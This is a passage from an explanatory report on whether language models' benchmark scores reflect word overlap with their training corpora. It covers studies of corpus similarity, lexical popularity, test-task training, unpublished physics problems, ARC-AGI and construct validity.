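The perplexity of the correct answer seems closer to what likelihood scoring measures, but the score also depends on the wrong answers. Suppose all answers are one token long. In a task with yes-or-no answers, a model performing at chance gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.5, which is a perplexity of 2. In another task, the answers are unusual names. The model gives the correct name a probability of 0.001, which is a perplexity of 1,000, and every wrong name a probability of 0.00001. It gets every question in the second task right, despite the much higher perplexity.

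### One task in several languages

Yauney and colleagues tested whether models do better on tasks whose text is more like their pre-training data, which they call the similarity hypothesis. They began by keeping the task the same and changing its language. One task was to decide whether a forum post came from a site about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. They used Google Translate to translate 1,000 English posts into several other languages. The second task, XNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and it already exists in many languages.

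The researchers tested Pythia-6.9B, an open base model trained on the Pile, which is mostly English. On the forum task, accuracy fell as the KL divergence between the token frequencies of the posts and those of the Pile rose. English had the lowest divergence and the highest accuracy. When they translated only part of each English text, accuracy tended to fall gradually as the translated share grew.

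The match was only good enough to separate English from the other languages. Yauney and colleagues note that the divergence does not allow fine comparisons among languages far from the corpus. Kim and colleagues found the same with Global-PIQA and a 3.36-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 46% for French, 50% for Spanish, 58% for German, 49% for Chinese and 52% for Arabic, listed in order of rising UCE. Most of these scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so they could hardly vary with UCE.

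Translation also changes more than word frequencies. A faulty translation can remove the clue a question depends on, and a text that switches language halfway through is odd in itself. But the underlying question stays the same, so the comparison largely avoids differences in task difficulty.

### Different tasks and the same corpus

The main test used about 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a small and varied selection from BIG-bench. Yauney and colleagues computed how similar each task's text was to the pre-training corpus, then checked whether models scored higher on the more similar tasks. Because the tasks had different numbers of options, they rescaled accuracy so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100.

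Besides Pythia, they tested two models whose pre-training corpus was C4. T5 v1.1 XL had no other training, while Flan-T5 XL had also been trained to follow instructions on more than 1,800 tasks. The next table gives the rank correlations between similarity and zero-shot score. If the hypothesis were right, KL divergence and perplexity should correlate negatively with score, because lower values mean more similar text, and the other measures should correlate positively.

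| Measure | Expected sign | Pythia-6.9B | T5 v1.1 XL | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of bigrams | − | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.67 |
| MAUVE | + | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Cosine similarity, closest document | + | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Cosine similarity, closest 1,000 | + | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Perplexity of the question | − | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Perplexity of the correct answer | − | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.21 |

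Most of the correlations for the two base models are close to zero. The largest, 0.44, has the wrong sign, meaning that Pythia did better on tasks where the correct answers were less predictable to it. Differences in the form of the answers, as in the example with unusual names, could produce this.

None of the correlations is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which guards against mistaking a chance result among many tests for a real effect. Yauney and colleagues ran 30 tests, including some with two worked examples in the prompt, so they required a p-value below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. With about 16 tasks, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.7 to meet that threshold, so the tests could easily miss a true correlation of 0.4 or 0.5. They acknowledge that the correction makes real effects easier to miss, but they found nothing significant with a less strict correction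 either.

The exception is Flan-T5 XL, the model that performed best. Its correlation with bigram divergence was −0.67 without examples (p = 0.005) and −0.64 with two (p = 0.007). A model that barely beats guessing on most tasks has little variation in its scores for similarity to explain, so it makes sense that a relationship would appear first in the strongest model. But Flan-T5 XL also learned from many tasks after pre-training, which the measure leaves out because it compares the benchmark only with C4. The result justifies repeating the test with stronger base models and more tasks.

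### Similar and dissimilar items within a task

Some tasks are harder than others, which could hide an effect of similarity. Yauney and colleagues therefore also compared items within the same task. The items that Pythia answered correctly were not significantly closer to any document in the Pile than the items it got wrong. The result was the same for T5 and its training data, C4.

They also found no relationship in GLUE, a set of older tasks that test sentence understanding. The models did no better than guessing on these tasks after pre-training alone, so the researchers used a version of T5 with three billion parameters that had also trained on GLUE examples. Its accuracy on an item did not depend on how similar the item was to a document in C4 or to an example in GLUE's training set.

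These comparisons use only the embedding similarity to the closest documents. A question about magnets may closely match a page that sells magnets but never mentions what they attract. The measure also doesn't show how many pages state a fact. The null result is therefore good evidence against the idea that one similar document is enough, but weaker evidence against an effect of frequency.

### The same text with a harder question

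Yauney and colleagues reused the forum posts for a different task, telling whether the author had posted before or after noon. The texts were practically the same, so their similarity to the Pile was too, but accuracy dropped to chance in every language.

The two tasks have nearly the same distribution of texts, p(x), but different distributions of answers given the text, p(y | x). A post about brake cables clearly belongs on the bicycle site, but it contains almost no information about the time of day. A measure computed only from the text can't distinguish the two tasks. High similarity is therefore not enough for a high score, although it may still help when the text contains the answer.

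The measures also disagreed about which BIG-bench Lite tasks were most similar to the corpus. Lower KL divergence went with higher MAUVE, as expected, but the correlations were only −0.36 for C4 and −0.41 for the Pile. MAUVE and the highest cosine similarity should both rise with similarity, but the correlation between them was −0.48 for C4 and −0.38 for the Pile. None of these correlations was significant, and with so few tasks, moderate correlations are hard to distinguish from chance. But if the measures all captured the same property well, the correlations would be much stronger. The bicycle example shows how two of the measures can capture different things.

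### Why the results differ from the corpus comparison

Kim and colleagues found that lower UCE goes with higher scores, while Yauney and colleagues found almost no relationship between similarity and scores. The two results are compatible, because the studies compare different things. Kim and colleagues keep the benchmark fixed and change the corpus. In the main test by Yauney and colleagues, the corpus stays fixed and the task changes. A simple model of a score shows why this matters:

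score(B, A) = a(B) − s × KL(B, A)

Here a(B) is the score a model would get on benchmark B if the corpus matched its words perfectly, and s is how much the score drops for each bit of mismatch. When we compare two corpora on the same benchmark, a(B) is the same for both, so their scores differ only because of mismatch. Two benchmarks compared with the same corpus also differ in a(B), and this difference can be far larger than the effect of mismatch.

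The scores of the 3.36-billion-parameter models from Kim and colleagues show both patterns.

| Benchmark | Trained on C4 | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | UCE 12.03 bits, accuracy 83.9% | UCE 11.47 bits, accuracy 90.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | UCE 11.47 bits, accuracy 26.8% | UCE 11.08 bits, accuracy 38.8% |

On each benchmark, models score higher when trained on the corpus with the lower UCE. But for each corpus, scores are much lower on the benchmark with the lower UCE. SciQ with FineWeb-Edu and ARC-Challenge with C4 have nearly the same UCE, yet their scores differ by 64 percentage points. One reason is that SciQ supplies a passage that often contains the answer, while ARC-Challenge questions were chosen because simple methods fail on them.

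The same holds across all nine benchmarks that Kim and colleagues scored by accuracy. Within a single corpus, the rank correlation between a benchmark's UCE and its accuracy is 0.25 for DCLM, 0.15 for FineWeb-Edu and 0.05 for C4, whereas a useful predictor would have a clearly negative correlation. UCE is not suited to this comparison because it also includes each benchmark's own entropy, but the result shows that data with a consistent effect within benchmarks can still show no effect between them.

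Yauney and colleagues also suggest that their result may be due to all the benchmarks being so close to C4 and the Pile that the remaining differences are too small to affect scores. The differences between English benchmarks are small compared with those between languages. With DCLM, the ten English benchmarks in the corpus comparison have UCEs between 10.9 and 11.9 bits, while the French questions in Global-PIQA are at 19.8.

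But small differences can still matter. In the selection experiments on DCLM, accuracy on the targeted tasks rose by about 14 pp for each one-bit drop in UCE. An effect this large would be easy to see if the benchmarks were equally hard, but not when other causes separate their scores by 60 pp or more. Differences in difficulty are therefore the more likely explanation, though a narrow range of similarity would make the effect even harder to find.

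Yauney and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hypothesis. Their models had at most about seven billion parameters, and other measures might work better. They suggested testing whether similarity causes higher scores by pre-training models on text chosen to be more or less similar to particular tasks. The selection experiments by Kim and colleagues are a test of this kind.

### How often words and phrases occur

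Researchers have also counted how often the words or phrases of each question occur in the training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) did this for arithmetic, and Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did it for factual questions. Yauney and colleagues summarize this work as showing that models are more often right when a question involves a common number, such as 24, or a frequently mentioned person, such as Obama.

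Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, extend the idea to phrases. They studied four open base models, OLMo 1B and 7B and Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, whose training data are public and searchable. Their popularity score works as follows:

1. Take every run of seven tokens in an answer option and look up how often it occurs in the model's training data.
2. Give each run a score from 1 to 10, according to which tenth of all the runs in the test set it belongs to.
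3. Average these scores over the option.
4. Subtract the wrong option's average from the right option's, and divide by the right option's average.

If the right option averages 7 and the wrong one 5, the result is 2/7, or about 0.29. A negative result means the wrong option's phrases are more common on average. For LAMBADA, which has no options, the researchers use the average for the whole passage.

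They applied this to eight tasks. Four test what they call functional knowledge, the ability to use language together with knowledge of the world: LAMBADA, PIQA, COPA (choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The other four come from BLiMP and test formal knowledge, meaning grammar, by checking whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

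When Ruzzetti and colleagues split each task at the median popularity, the models tended to score higher on the more popular half. The difference reached 20% on PIQA but was marginal on the grammar tasks and absent on WinoGrande. The weak effect on grammar fits Kim and colleagues' finding that UCE did not predict scores on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. DCLM matched BLiMP's words best, but the 1.33-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 61.0%, compared with 80.5% for C4 and 80.9% for FineWeb-Edu.

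Unlike the embedding comparison by Yauney and colleagues, this test found differences within tasks. One likely reason is that it compares the right option with the wrong one, as likelihood scoring does, instead of measuring whether the question resembles some document. But a phrase can be common because it describes something true or sensible. People write about eating soup with a spoon more often than with a fork because that is how they eat it. The higher accuracy on popular items may therefore reflect practical knowledge the model learned from the text, not only a preference for familiar wording.

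### Replacing words with synonyms

To separate the effects of wording and knowledge, Ruzzetti and colleagues replaced the nouns and verbs in the test items with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The replacements were generally less common in the training data than the originals. A model that relied only on meaning should do about equally well on both versions. The next table shows the results for OLMo 7B on seven of the tasks.

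| Task | Original | With synonyms | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 70.75% | 54.03% | 16.7 pp |
| PIQA | 79.22% | 64.58% | 14.6 pp |
| COPA | 85.00% | 65.00% | 20.0 pp |
| WinoGrande | 69.14% | 62.27% | 6.9 pp |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 94.65% | 83.06% | 11.6 pp |
| Subject–verb agreement | 89.65% | 75.98% | 13.7 pp |
| Argument structure | 82.08% | 70.08% | 12.0 pp |

For the eighth task, on matching words like "himself" to the right noun, the study reports two different accuracies for OLMo 7B on the original items, 75.75% and 99.20%.

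Ruzzetti and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on surface features of the text, especially in functional tasks. They report each drop as a percentage of the original score, which makes the contrast between the two groups look sharper than it does in percentage points. Every task in the table except LAMBADA has two options, so guessing scores about 50%. OLMo 7B lost about half of its advantage over guessing on PIQA and 57% on COPA, but only 26% to 37% on the three grammar tasks. WinoGrande, at 36%, again resembles the grammar tasks.

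The experiment resembles the paraphrase test that Kim and colleagues propose, and it suggests that wording itself matters. But the size of the effect is uncertain because many of the altered sentences are odd. For example, "The woman was arrested. She committed assault" became "The woman was collared. She perpetrated assault". In one grammar item, "explore that museum" became "search that museum", which changes the meaning.

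In the published LAMBADA example, the replaced word appears to be the last one, which the model has to predict. A good model should assign a lower probability to a less natural word there, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the model failed to understand the passage. The researchers had another language model check 50 examples from each subtask, and it judged that about 95% kept their meaning. But it was instructed not to count unusual words against a sentence. Human scores on the altered items would show how much harder they are.

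Ruzzetti and colleagues also looked at items a model answered correctly at first but incorrectly after the change. For OLMo 7B on COPA, the average popularity of these items fell from 8.46 to 2.87. But replacing common words with rarer ones lowers the popularity of most items, including those the model still gets right. Showing that the loss of popularity caused the errors would require a larger fall among the items that changed from right to wrong than among the others.

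Copied test items do not seem to explain these results. The researchers checked whether each model could complete an item word for word from its first half, and ran membership tests. Using these results to predict which questions a model would answer correctly was generally no better than assuming it would answer them all correctly. Models can therefore be more accurate on items with familiar phrases even when there is no sign that they remember the whole item.

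Ruzzetti and colleagues cite *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2025) as further evidence that performance on tasks requiring a lot of knowledge depends on close similarity between test and training text. The study traces models' abilities back to their pre-training data.

### Searching for text that predicts scores

All these studies choose a measure of similarity first and then check whether it predicts scores. In *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) instead search ordinary text for the tokens whose perplexity best predicts models' scores on a benchmark. They call these tokens the benchmark's signature.

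They used 32 models, 89 benchmarks and about 8.45 billion tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of training text. Each model read the tokens with some preceding context, which gave 32 perplexities per token. For each benchmark, the researchers then computed a correlation for every token j:

γ(j) = Σ sign(y(k) − y(l)) × (r(k) − r(l))

The sum runs over all pairs of models k and l. Here y is a model's benchmark score, and r is its rank by perplexity on the token, with the lowest perplexity ranked 1. Suppose three models score 70%, 60% and 50% and have perplexities of 3, 5 and 9 on a token. Their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and the three pairs contribute −1, −2 and −1, so γ is −4. This is the lowest possible value for three models, and it means that models with higher scores always had lower perplexity on the token.

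For most tokens, the correlation was close to zero. The researchers kept the about 17 million tokens with the strongest correlations. They then built a regression by repeatedly adding the token that most improved the prediction, stopping when the improvement no longer justified the added complexity.

With so many candidates and only 32 models, some tokens will predict the scores by luck. If all 8.45 billion tokens were independent random noise, about 300 would have an ordinary correlation of 0.8 or stronger with the scores. Wu and colleagues checked whether their regressions also work for unseen models, and report that the method is robust. But they chose these tokens because the tokens predict scores, so the signatures do not show that text resembling a benchmark predicts scores.

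The content of the signatures is more informative. For benchmarks that test knowledge of a field, the signature tends to come from text about that field. The cosine similarity between the text and a description of what the benchmark tests reached 0.4 for social science. For logical reasoning and some other general abilities, the text had little to do with the ability. Wu and colleagues suggest that logic benchmarks also require a model to follow instructions and handle the question format, which may account for more of the difference between models than logic does.

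Question format strongly influenced scores. Models that did well on one benchmark generally did well on others of the same family or format, with correlations of around 0.8. Scores on MMLU's history questions correlated more with scores on its chemistry questions than with scores on another history benchmark. The similarity of the questions' content, measured with embeddings, was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, whether or not two benchmarks tested the same field.

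The signatures were less sensitive to format. They had an average correlation of 0.285 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.105 between benchmarks of different types. Mathematics and logic had a correlation of 0.21, as one might expect of related abilities, while coding correlated only weakly with most other types.

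## What does a small gap say about general ability?

Suppose the gap between a benchmark and the web is small, in the sense that both use words in nearly the same proportions. The benchmark may still test more than how well a model has absorbed the web. Chung and Kim came close to denying this in the February version of their study, where they wrote that scores often reflect statistical alignment "rather than abstract generalization". That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In the November version, Kim and colleagues make the weaker claim that word alignment accounts for only part of a score, alongside ability. Contrary to a popular view, correct answers to unseen questions don't prove a general ability either.

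### From matching words to a verdict on ability

The argument for the February conclusion has three steps:

1. The words of standard benchmarks have nearly the same distribution as the words of the pre-training corpus.
2. On a given benchmark, models score higher after training on a corpus that matches its words more closely.
3. Scores therefore reflect the statistical match and not generalization.

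High coverage alone does not establish the first step, because a corpus can contain nearly all of a benchmark's words and still use them in different proportions. On most of the English benchmarks in the study, models did score higher after training on a better-matched corpus, though UCE did not predict scores on the grammar benchmark BLiMP. Chung and Kim count MathQA, a set of math word problems, as another exception. But their 1.33-billion-parameter models scored only 22% to 23% on it, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so any effect of the match would have been hard to detect.

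The third step does not follow, because UCE depends only on the words of the benchmark, while the score also depends on which answers are correct. Suppose someone changed the answer key so that every question had a different correct option. The text would stay the same, and so would its UCE with every corpus. But a model that had scored 70% could now score at most 30%, because all the answers it had right would now be wrong.

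Scores also vary widely when the match stays the same. The next table shows ARC-Easy results for models trained on FineWeb-Edu.

| Parameters | Training tokens | UCE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8.5 billion | 11.19 bits | 57.0% |
| 400 million | 26 billion | 11.19 bits | 62.4% |
| 1.33 billion | 26 billion | 11.19 bits | 65.9% |
| 3.36 billion | 60 billion | 11.19 bits | 73.7% |

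Accuracy rises by almost 17 percentage points with no change in UCE. That is more than the 13-point gap between the largest models trained on C4 and on FineWeb-Edu. Chung and Kim attribute the benefit of longer training to the model seeing each word more times. This can't explain the improvement from 400 million to 1.33 billion parameters, since both models trained on 26 billion tokens and saw each word about equally often. The larger model must have learned something from the same text besides how often its words occur. It may have learned facts, common phrases or ways of reasoning, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

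Chung and Kim also argue from data compression that benchmarks are close to training corpora. Models that predict their training text better tend to score higher on benchmarks, and a compression program that suits one text will suit another only if the two share patterns. But a correlation across models cannot show how large the KL divergence is, because the divergence compares two collections of text and is the same for every model. The correlation would also appear if better learners picked up rules that carry over to quite different material, as people who do well in physics often do well in engineering.

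Better-matched training text may explain a lead of a few points, which is about the size of the gains in the selection experiments. If one model leads another by three points on ARC, and its developer used ARC to choose the training text, the lead is weak evidence of greater general ability. Tests that the developer didn't use to choose the text would provide better evidence. Selecting text for a single benchmark, as in some of the BETR experiments, can produce a much larger lead.

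### What unseen questions prove

If a model correctly answers a question that was not in its training data, it has generalized in a limited sense. Suppose a model has seen the sums of a million of the 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and then adds all the others correctly. It can't have memorized all the answers, because it saw only about 1% of the pairs. It has learned to add four-digit numbers, even though the test sums come from the same distribution as the training sums. A small gap between training and test performance is therefore compatible with real ability. But the result doesn't show whether the model can add eight-digit numbers.

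A model usually has other ways to get a benchmark question right besides using the intended ability. It may guess, prefer the option with the more familiar phrase, or have seen the question in other words. It may also have practised on very similar questions, as Olmo 3 had when its scores rose on MuSR mysteries it had never seen. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on exact copies of half the MBPP programming exercises raised accuracy by 17 points on that half and by only 2 on the rest. Testing on unseen questions would have exposed the memorization on MBPP but not the practice for MuSR, where the questions were already unseen.

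To learn how far an ability extends, evaluators need to know how the new questions differ from the ones the model trained on.

### Practice for the test task

Training can also prepare a model for a type of question without including any test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation during training. For example, developers may add questions with answers to the pre-training text, or choose the text by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers do not regard this as cheating, but show that it distorts comparisons between models.

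They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. To compare models fairly, they estimated the computation used in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²² operations. They then fitted the equation

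A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is computation, r is the accuracy expected from guessing, and c marks the amount of computation at which models begin to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal computation. The lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for unequal practice by giving every model the same practice before the test. They trained all 56 models further on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and separately on about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant on both tests. To check the method, they gave extra practice to only some copies of the older models, which produced a lead much like the one newer models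 had over older ones. The lead disappeared when they then gave both groups the same further practice.

The newer models' lead on MMLU came mainly from being better at its question format, in which the prompt usually lists the options under letters and the model picks a letter. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when each option was scored by its likelihood, but they had a large lead when the same questions were given lettered options. Switching MMLU from letters to likelihood scoring removed the lead there. Memorized test questions are an unlikely explanation, since a model that remembered the answers should benefit in either format.

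These results point to another way a corpus can raise scores without matching the benchmark's words much better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that corpora known for high quality may simply contain more material that resembles test tasks. Their example is DCLM, whose developers used instructions with answers to train its filter. The small difference in UCE leaves most of DCLM's large lead over C4 on ARC-Easy unexplained, and task-like material could account for some of that lead.

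The adjustment also changes rankings. On GSM8K, it moved the 56 models by an average of 7.7 places, and one moved by 21. But equal scores after practice do not prove that the models were equally able before it. The further training may give a weaker model an ability that a stronger one already had, and that difference matters to a user who wants a model that works immediately. The method also needs suitable practice material, which may be expensive or may not exist. The researchers compare their approach to the aftermath of the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

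### Familiar words and altered problems

A more direct test of ability keeps the wording familiar and changes what the model must work out. The magnet question could begin, "Suppose magnets attracted wood but not iron." The rest of the question would stay the same, so the UCE would hardly change, but the right answer would be the wooden spoon. A model that only followed the usual associations of "magnet" would still choose the iron nail.

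Other alterations leave the solution unchanged. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which paraphrasing, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, drastically changed scores. Someone who understands a problem should be able to solve it whether it is about Anna or Omar. A lower score after such a change suggests that the original score depended partly on wording, but the model may still know the method and apply it less reliably.

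Tests can also vary the numbers in their problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, discuss benchmarks that reuse AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The numbers in its problems keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) includes much harder altered problems, among 50 unpublished research calculations collected from physics specialists. Contributors often took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed it so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. For example, one published paper studied a type of black hole in five-dimensional spacetime, and the altered problem requires a similar calculation in four dimensions. It is easy to see that the paper is relevant, but its formulas give the wrong answer unless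 the solver adapts them.

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the paper and used the five-dimensional formulas anyway. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took the starting values from a related paper, although the prompt gave different ones. It avoided this mistake when it had no web access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved both problems. So some models fall back on familiar material when a problem has changed, but language models can avoid this.

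### Problems without published answers

The physics problems also test whether a model can find answers that are not in its training data. As far as the researchers know, no answer was public when the models were tested. Each answer is a number or a sequence of numbers that a model could not plausibly guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The models worked as agents that could write and run programs, and they attempted the whole set once with web access and once without.

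| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI tools while solving their problems. But leaks are a poor explanation for several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers. These answers seemed wrong at first, until the specialists checked and found errors in their own solutions. A model that had copied those solutions would have repeated the errors.

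Familiarity with the literature still mattered. Many of the problems rely on formulas from published papers, yet most models did about as well without web access as with it. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. One problem uses notation that a person could not understand without the paper that introduced it. In such cases, the model recalls what it has read and adapts it to reach a new result. Memory and generalization both contribute to the answer, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other.

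The problems are a limited test of generalization because they extend earlier results with known techniques. Chandra and colleagues call this "turn-the-crank" research and add that physicists must also build theories and decide which questions are worth asking. In their experience, current agents are poor judges of what is interesting.

Proofs of open conjectures go further beyond the training data. Chandra and colleagues count the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and a conjecture about percolation among the important mathematical problems that AI agents have solved. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The percolation conjecture concerns an endless grid in which each link is open with the same probability. Above a critical probability, the open links form an infinite connected cluster. The conjecture was that no such cluster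 exists at exactly the critical probability. Computers have checked both proofs.

The words in these problems, such as "fluid", "grid" and "probability", are common in mathematical writing. A training corpus could also contain the conjectures, partial results and useful methods, but not the finished proofs, because nobody had found them. In another case, an AI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The literature repeated the false conjecture, so a model that merely followed the literature would have reached the wrong conclusion.

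One new proof is enough to refute the idea that language models can only repeat answers from their training data. It doesn't show how often they succeed on new problems, or how a much smaller model answers a school science question.

The evidence about word overlap comes almost entirely from small base models, and likelihood scoring did not let them write out intermediate steps. Current models are trained extensively after pre-training, reason before they answer, and often use tools. Vocabulary may still affect what they learn during pre-training, but the word-overlap results cannot show how much of that effect remains in their final scores.

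### Skill and the ability to learn

Whether a small gap matters also depends on what people mean by general ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this standard, a high score on familiar material is weak evidence of intelligence, even if the model has never seen the exact questions.

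Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, which are unrelated to the ARC science questions, put this idea into practice. ARC-AGI-2 consists of coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own rule to discover. ARC-AGI-3 uses simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the goal and the rules. The tests contain hardly any prose, so shared vocabulary with web text cannot explain good results.

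Systems have improved quickly on both tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in this year's competition solved 91.25% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03% for last year's winner. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels.

The model's ARC-AGI-3 score depended heavily on its harness, the software that connects it to the game. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. With a harness that also preserves its reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar case with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical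 problem, but did badly on these puzzle games until the company changed how the model retained earlier reasoning.

Which harness is fairer depends on the purpose of the test. If users normally run the model with its reasoning preserved, the standard harness underestimates the performance they will get. If the test is meant to compare models under identical conditions, using a special harness for one company's models makes the comparison harder.

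The results are strong evidence that current systems can work out unfamiliar rules, but they do not show whether the systems learn as efficiently as people. The human comparison counts only actions within a game, not the enormous amount of text the model was trained on or the human player's years of experience. Competitors also know what kind of puzzle to expect and can build systems for it. The ARC-AGI-2 result therefore shows more about learning new rules within that format than about learning skills in general.

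### Broad competence

People who want to use a model may care less about how efficiently it learned. Tax returns contain new numbers every year, but the rules change slowly, so a system can be useful even if it only handles returns that closely resemble ones it has seen. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ask why developers should not train a model using what they know about the tasks ahead. Chandra and colleagues see no reason for a physicist to deny an assistant access to the literature, and consider results with web access a better guide to the assistant's usefulness.

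On this view, a benchmark close to the training data can still be sound, because the training distribution may be wide enough to include most of what users will ask. But the benchmark must also represent users' work, which a small gap between benchmark and corpus doesn't guarantee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of the research organization Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Models can therefore score high on benchmarks and still perform inadequately on ordinary work.

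### Does the test measure what it names?

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem in measuring personality traits with questionnaires. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the property it is supposed to measure. Kearns applies this idea to language models by distinguishing a model's benchmark score from its underlying capability. Kearns argues that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics test.

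Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Their paper separates the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task and the scoring rule. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the scoring rule requires an exact match with the right answer. A weakness in the task or the scoring can make a score misleading even if the model has never seen the questions.

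Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark had construct validity. About 78% defined the phenomenon their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, though these matter when models are only a few points apart. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points from the choice of questions alone.

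Whether word overlap is a problem depends on what ARC is meant to measure, which is a question of construct validity. If ARC is meant to measure knowledge of school science, a model that has read more about science should score higher, and the shared vocabulary is partly a sign of relevant learning. That advantage is a source of error if ARC is meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar situations, so the same overlap in words counts against only this second interpretation of the score.

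Kearns suggests combining many benchmarks, since the faults of one should matter less in a large collection. But larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so statistical methods based only on which scores rise together can lead researchers to mistake model size for a capability. Kearns's method accounts for size separately, and it predicted scores on "out-of-distribution" benchmarks better than an earlier approach. In that study, the term means benchmarks left out when fitting the method, not text that the language models had never seen.

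Averaging scores across benchmarks reduces only the errors that differ between them. If all the benchmarks use lettered answer options, a model that has practised that format will have an advantage on every one, and averaging will not remove it.
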